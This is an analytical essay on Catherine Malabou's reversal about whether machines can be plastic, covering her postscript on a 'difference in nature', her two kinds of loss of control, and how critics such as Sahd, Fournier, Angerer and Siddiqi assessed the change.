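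Dewey wanted an "experimental democracy" in which people pool their points of view, and he hoped that schools would work as cooperative communities. Malabou combines this idea of collective intelligence with the theorist Pierre Lévy's hopes for the internet, making it a synthesis of human and technical plasticity (pp. 125–126). Her main example of how easily this can go wrong is online university courses. They could open education to everyone, but she fears that they increase insecure teaching work and may be meant for students too poor for elite universities (p. 123). She also quotes Jacques Rancière's warning that a system of domination produces only its own kind of collective intelligence.

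Political responsibility is the one thing Malabou still reserves for human beings. "Never will there be a community of machines," she writes, and whatever machines create will have a political and ethical character only if people give it one (p. 161). She has good evidence that people are responsible at present. Elon Musk warns of disaster from AI while promoting it, and Mark Zuckerberg speaks of a global community while Facebook alone writes the rules (pp. 152–157). But these examples don't show that machines could never share that responsibility. If a machine can interrupt its own routines, as she argues in the third chapter, she needs to explain why it could not come to do so.

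### A difference in nature

In her April 2018 postscript, Malabou says that the growing resemblance between human and artificial brains produces a dissimilarity. Algorithms have become so fast and powerful that the biological can no longer compete with them. There is now "a difference in nature" between the two, no longer one of degree (p. 150).

Taken literally, this contradicts the third chapter. Malabou says that brain-like computers break away from "any isomorphism with the human brain," meaning any sameness of structure. Near the end she imagines a community with machines with which "we share nothing in common" (p. 161), although plasticity was supposed to be what brains and machines had in common. Yet she insists that her main idea is unaltered (p. 151).

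Weakening Malabou's earlier claim can make her position consistent. The weaker claim is that brains and some computers share the principle that activity reshapes the system, but differ enormously in what they do with it. This also fits her refusal to choose between opposition and identity, but it gives up strict structural identity.

Malabou therefore does return to a boundary, but in 2018 it rests on something the machine has and the brain lacks, the reverse of her position in 2004, so the difference no longer makes humans look superior. Her support for it is thin, because speed is clearly a difference of degree. She adds that algorithms also improvise and imitate styles, which is meant to show that more than quantity is involved (p. 150), but people do both too, so these abilities add to the resemblance. Ownership, copying or the absence of a body might have given her a better argument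 for a difference in nature, but she develops none of them.

### The fourth blow and two ways of losing control

Sigmund Freud wrote that science had dealt human self-love three blows. Copernicus showed that the earth is not the center of the universe, Darwin that humans descend from animals, and psychoanalysis that the ego is not master in its own house. Malabou adds a fourth, the capture of intelligence by a simulation that goes beyond it (p. 164). She thinks people should accept this blow and "reinvent trust." She regards transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings until they match machines, as a refusal to accept the blow (p. 162).

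Accepting the blow means accepting a loss of control, and Malabou distinguishes two kinds (pp. 153–154). In the first, machines escape human control and defeat us. She dismisses this as science fiction that makes no sense, and says that the people who spread this fear intend to keep control themselves. In the second, people voluntarily give up the competitive, individualistic power that now governs the digital world and decide together. The technology companies would have to give up control, and she doubts that any is ready to.

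The distinction is useful, because fear of machines can distract from the question of who owns them. But both losses can happen together. A machine that its owner could not control might also escape the control of a democratic assembly, so sharing power does not remove the danger of losing it. Malabou also dismisses that danger surprisingly quickly, given that she had earlier endorsed the forecast of machines that rewrite their own programs and become "their own authors" (p. 90).

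The letting go that Malabou recommends involves a good deal of control in practice. She welcomes the European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robotics and its accompanying proposals for a specialist agency and a code of conduct for engineers, but wants citizens to have a larger say than it provides (pp. 159–161). She anticipates the objection that she is asking people to control their lack of control, and answers that only a new mindset can break the loop (p. 161). Her policy is sensible enough, but it amounts to moving control from companies to the public, which is an odd thing to call a "loss" of control.

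### What she has said since

Malabou has not gone back to the view that machines lack plasticity, but she has not given them a fixed place in her account of it either. Iacobone (2025), in *Plasticity*, an issue of the journal *Philosophy Kitchen*, quotes a 2019 conversation in which Malabou named the four main lines of her work on the concept: Hegel's dialectic, Freud's view of the psyche, the plasticity of the brain, and the relation of organisms to their surroundings. Artificial intelligence was not among them, although the French edition of the book in which she had supposedly changed her mind had come out two years earlier.

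She has continued to discuss AI in public. It was one of the topics of *Philosophy and its Other Scene(s)*, a March 2024 interview on the Crisis and Critique Podcast. The hosts of another podcast, Disintegrator, describe their episode *Spirit* (2025) as a conversation that moved from AI to education, anarchism and feminism, linked by the theme of autonomy, including the autonomy of language. This seems to extend the third chapter, where she had already moved from machines to schools and democracy through the self-moving side of automatism.

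Malabou gave her most considered later statement in an interview with the philosopher Tyler M. Williams, published in *Plasticity* (Malabou, 2022), a collection of her essays. She told him that the concept of plasticity makes sense only because it has many meanings and many empirical instances, which leaves room for machines. But she added that the brain "is not one object among others" (p. 310). It embodies the concept, and she uses it as her model of a network in which several logics work at once. This is compatible with her retraction, because a model need not be the only instance, but it fits better with an overlap between brains and machines than with their identity.

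## How commentators assessed the reversal

The literature on Malabou's retraction is small, consisting mostly of short book reviews, plus one full-length article from Brazil. The reviews tend to spend more space on her history of intelligence testing than on her change of mind, but some reviewers describe the change in strong terms. Bruce Clarke (2021), in *Cybernetics, Intelligence, and Cosmotechnics*, calls it a "conversion." Marie-Luise Angerer (2019), in *Synaptic Chips, Non-Cognizers, and Wild Minds*, sums up Malabou's message as "Sorry, wrong direction."

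The American book trade was less interested. Publishers Weekly found the book "directionless and unprovocative" in November 2018. The reviewer reported its conclusion that human intelligence is no different from artificial intelligence, but not that Malabou had once argued the opposite. Library Journal presented the merging of natural and artificial intelligence as the last of three stages in the history of a concept. This indifference is understandable, because many people had already said by 2018 that brains and computers were alike. The retraction is interesting mostly because Malabou had built a theory of freedom on the opposite view, and readers who did not know the earlier book would see only a familiar conclusion.

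Some of the praise also does not address Malabou's reversal. The bookseller Schweitzer Online quotes a sentence from the literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles's (2020) review in *Critical Inquiry* that praises Malabou's precise prose and calls her conclusions "realistic yet hopeful."

### Plasticity applied to its author

Carolyn Shread, Malabou's translator, gives the warmest response, treating the retraction as an example of what Malabou's philosophy describes. In the foreword to *Morphing Intelligence*, she writes that Malabou "tears apart her previous claims" and that her thinking emerges "more plastic than ever" (pp. vii–viii). Hayles may have had a similar thought, since she titles her review "Morphing Malabou" in her own list of articles.

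Ekin Erkan (2020), reviewing the book for the journal *Chiasma*, draws on Hegel to interpret the retraction, which the review calls a "profound admission." Erkan applies to it a remark that the media theorist Alexander Galloway made in a 2010 seminar on Malabou: "the only true plasticity is the one that is changing into its opposite." On this reading, Malabou's reversal is itself an example of plasticity.

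Malabou's change of mind is not evidence for her theory of plasticity, because the theory would have fit just as well if she had not changed it. If she had defended her old view for another decade, a sympathetic reader could have said that plastic things hold their form under pressure, as marble does. People also change from true beliefs to false ones, which takes just as much plasticity.

The reading is still informative if it distinguishes a plastic change of mind from a flexible one. A flexible thinker yields to circumstances, while a plastic one resists for a time and then makes something of her own. Erkan quotes William James's definition of plasticity, which requires a structure "strong enough not to yield all at once." By that standard Malabou's record is mixed. Ivan Bricka's 2018 review in *Philosophiques*, *Catherine Malabou, Métamorphoses de l'intelligence*, quotes the phrase "réveillée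 d'un coup" (woken all at once), and a news story about a chip is the kind of pressure to which a flexible thinker would yield. But she didn't simply adopt the engineers' picture; she also drew on Dewey for an account of how habits interrupt themselves. Her third chapter is therefore a better example of plasticity than the admission Erkan quotes from it.

As a translator, Shread has a practical stake in the question, because plastic machines could put translators out of work. In her foreword, she expects translation software to become "smarter than us" eventually (p. x). Yet she also describes the translator's art as "alive and plastic" and likens it to life (p. xi), which restores the link between plasticity and living things that the book gives up. Her last sentence weakens that link again by allowing for translation "with a Blue Brain."

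### A reason that needs no chip

The Brazilian philosopher Luiz Felipe Sahd (2025), in *Catherine Malabou: plasticidade e metamorfose da inteligência*, also treats self-criticism as an admirable part of Malabou's method and points to earlier instances in her books of 2007 and 2009. He reconstructs an argument that would have required her to change her mind even if IBM had never built TrueNorth.

In Malabou's history of philosophers' dealings with psychology, Bergson responded to the measurement of intelligence by arguing that the higher form of thought was purely qualitative and could not be measured. Later philosophers found other ways to keep thought out of reach of the sciences. Malabou objects to this defensive habit and wants to stop purifying intelligence of whatever philosophers consider beneath it, and to think about it "with its stupidity" (p. 77 of the 2021 French edition). Sahd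 points out that Malabou had done the same thing as these philosophers in her own 2004 book. If intelligence comes from the plasticity of the brain, and plasticity is by definition what computers lack, then artificial intelligence can't be intelligence, whatever the machines turn out to do. Malabou had to give up that definition or repeat the move she criticized in Bergson.

This is the best case any of the commentators makes for the retraction, but it shows only that Malabou could not exclude machines by definition, not that any existing machine is plastic. For an example of one that is, Sahd returns to TrueNorth, which he says can modify some of its own parameters according to the data it processes. It could not, and by 2025 the chip was eleven years old. Angerer likewise repeats without comment that the chip "is a synapse," and Erkan credits synaptic chips with a plastic intelligence of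 their own.

Sahd also sees the change as part of a longer development in Malabou's thought. In *Before Tomorrow*, published in French in 2014, Malabou had argued that the basic structures of reason, which Kant took to be fixed in advance of experience, develop by epigenesis. According to Sahd, she had not yet connected this with plasticity, but the connection is clear in *Morphing Intelligence*, where what is plastic changes its form epigenetically, in exchange with its surroundings. The concept of plasticity must change in the same way, he argues, so plasticity cannot remain a property of the brain alone, and intelligence can now develop between brains and machines as well as inside either.

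On the Hegelian side of Sahd's account, a concept finds its form by meeting what denies it. He says Malabou confronts the philosophical sense of plasticity with scientific facts, and risks exploding it to see what resists. It's hard to see how the concept could fail this test, though, because he also reports that, for Malabou, even a form that is nothing is still a form and resists its own destruction. Elsewhere in the article, discussing another of her books, he warns that the concept may itself become shapeless when she applies it to everything, and he thinks her readings succeed when a particular problem gives the word a definite meaning. The retraction meets that condition where it concerns synapses and learning, but much less where it concerns the fate of a concept.

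### "Both forced and false"

Huzaifa Omair Siddiqi, reviewing the book for The Wire, is less impressed by the reversal. Siddiqi writes that the old opposition between programmed computers and plastic organisms was "of course, both forced and false." On this view, Malabou only recognized in 2015 what was already clear.

The "of course" in Siddiqi's review suggests that readers could have seen the mistake in 2004, but the review's evidence is recent. Siddiqi says that technological developments have "exploded" the thesis and mentions IBM's chips. If refuting the thesis took new hardware, it may have been reasonable before. Siddiqi could have made a stronger case that the thesis was wrong from the start, since neural networks that learn from examples were already running in the 1980s. "Forced" is an even better word than "false" because the earlier book itself allowed for a plastic machine for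 three pages. Siddiqi overlooks those pages and says Malabou claimed that a computer could "never" achieve the plasticity of the organic.

Clarke's review suggests that Malabou's first view was too simple in another way. Clarke discusses her together with the philosopher Yuk Hui, who distinguishes two images of cybernetics, one that reduces organisms to feedback systems and one that stays open to contingency and does not turn everything into calculation. If Hui is right, the "cybernetic metaphor" that Malabou pronounced finished in 2004 was only the reductive half of the subject. Bates's history of machines that were meant to break down and reorganize themselves belongs to the other half. Clarke also notes that "cybernetics" in Malabou's later book is shorthand for engineering programs that try to simulate synapses, so the retraction did not widen her view much.

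Clarke also thinks that Malabou ends up near Bergson, with "a sort of vitalist monism" in which organic life uses intelligence to carry itself over into machines. This is surprising, since she began by attacking Bergson's image of the brain as a telephone exchange, but she does insist in her preface that "there is one life only" (p. xviii). On this reading, Malabou would be accepting machines as an extension of life rather than in their own right. Clarke is less accurate in saying that Malabou no longer labors to distinguish organic from computational minds. That fits Malabou's third chapter, but in the postscript she asserts a difference in nature between the two.

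### Did she believe the promises too easily?

Tristan Fournier makes the most pointed criticism. His review appeared in French in January 2018 and in English, as *Intelligence, Still Artificial*, in May. He calls the book very stimulating and admires its use of Bourdieu and the psychologist Jean Piaget to anticipate later biology. But he regrets that Malabou is sometimes not critical enough and seems to believe "too easily in the promises of AI." He means the promises of a better understanding of diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, fewer household chores and safer work. He thinks a neoliberal logic of performance dictates these promises, and that they raise problems such as the medicalization of daily life and the confidentiality of personal data. He takes the word "their" in the French subtitle as a sign that she is keeping her distance from such issues.

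Fournier reviewed the 2017 French edition of Malabou's book, so his review should be judged only against what that edition contained. Malabou wrote her postscript criticizing Musk and Zuckerberg in April 2018, a month before the English version of his review appeared, but readers first saw it in the 2019 translation of the book. The third chapter was already in the French edition, and its complaints about television advertising and online courses concern the logic he says she sets aside. Erkan also points to a passage where she weighs the standardization of behavior against the equal sharing of intelligence (p. 128).

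Fournier has some textual support. He quotes Malabou's introduction, where she puts curiosity ahead of resistance by saying that political resistance to AI must not oppose the exploration of the new alliance between biology, philosophy and cybernetics (p. 30 of the 2017 French edition). His similar complaint about epigenetics is weaker. He says she treats it as a chance to invent oneself and neglects its deterministic uses in medicine, but by his own summary she denies "pure constructivism" and holds that the brain's development depends on its genetic envelope.

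Fournier's criticism is strongest on credulity, but he doesn't take it far enough. He writes that synaptic chips enable an AI system to access its source code and reprogram itself, and accepts this as evidence of some plasticity in the synthetic brain. TrueNorth could not do this. Fournier distrusts the motives of AI's promoters but believes one of their more extravagant technical claims. Siddiqi comes closer to the weak point by noting that Malabou did not foresee the failure of the Human Brain Project, and quotes the science writer Ed Yong on how hard it is to model even the 302 neurons of a roundworm. Malabou knew of the doubts about the project but drew no conclusion from them.

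The postscript supplies much of the politics that Fournier found missing, but it also states that the biological can no longer compete with algorithms, which gives further support to his charge of credulity. Angerer, who read the English edition, was not satisfied with the politics either. She finds that Malabou's "intelligent" loss of control stays within the usual frame of control, intervention and laws, such as those the European Union plans. To her it sounds a little like a defense prepared in advance, and she thinks Malabou comes close to commonplaces when she leaves the safe ground of philosophy. Angerer herself thinks that neither the EU nor political parties can reorganize the distribution of intelligence by themselves, but she offers no alternative institution.

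Angerer's review also covers books by Hayles and Steven Shaviro. Hayles groups living beings and technical systems together as "cognizers," in contrast to material processes and inorganic objects. Shaviro emphasizes sentience, which in Angerer's summary even a thermostat has, though it is not conscious. Unlike them, Malabou needed a retraction to bring people and machines closer together, because she had distinguished the two solely by plasticity.

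### Where the critics part

The critics disagree about whether Malabou's first view was ever tenable. Siddiqi thinks it was false all along, Fournier and Angerer treat it as overtaken by technology, and Sahd sees it as a stage the concept had to pass through. Leys would reject it on other grounds, since her objection to deriving freedom from biology holds whatever computers can do. Erkan, Siddiqi, Fournier, Angerer and Sahd all accept too readily that the chips were a good reason to abandon the first view, and none of them asks whether TrueNorth could learn.

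The commentators disagree most about whether the idea of brain plasticity has lost its political force. Shread includes the brain's power to shape politics among the claims that Malabou demolishes, although Malabou does not expressly withdraw that one. Erkan sees and welcomes a move from political economy to more practical questions, and connects Malabou's call for a public say over algorithms with the EU's ethics guidelines of April 2019 and San Francisco's ban on police use of facial recognition. Siddiqi thinks the book makes Malabou's original question, what we should do with our brain, more urgent, but finds her advice to be "creative otherwise" unclear and suspects that Malabou herself is perplexed.

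Sahd sees the reversal as a loss. He writes that plasticity has become ambiguous and is no longer a philosophical shield against ideology. This leaves a somewhat disillusioned bet that emancipation is still possible, made "without hope of an answer" (p. 122 of the 2021 edition), although he reads the book's conclusion as ultimately hopeful.

His assessment is the most convincing. In 2004 Malabou could tell an employer who demanded flexibility that he had misunderstood the brain. Once a technology company can call its own product plastic, using the word no longer shows which side someone is on. Erkan's examples suggest why this loss is bearable, since a city can ban facial recognition without deciding whether the software is plastic.
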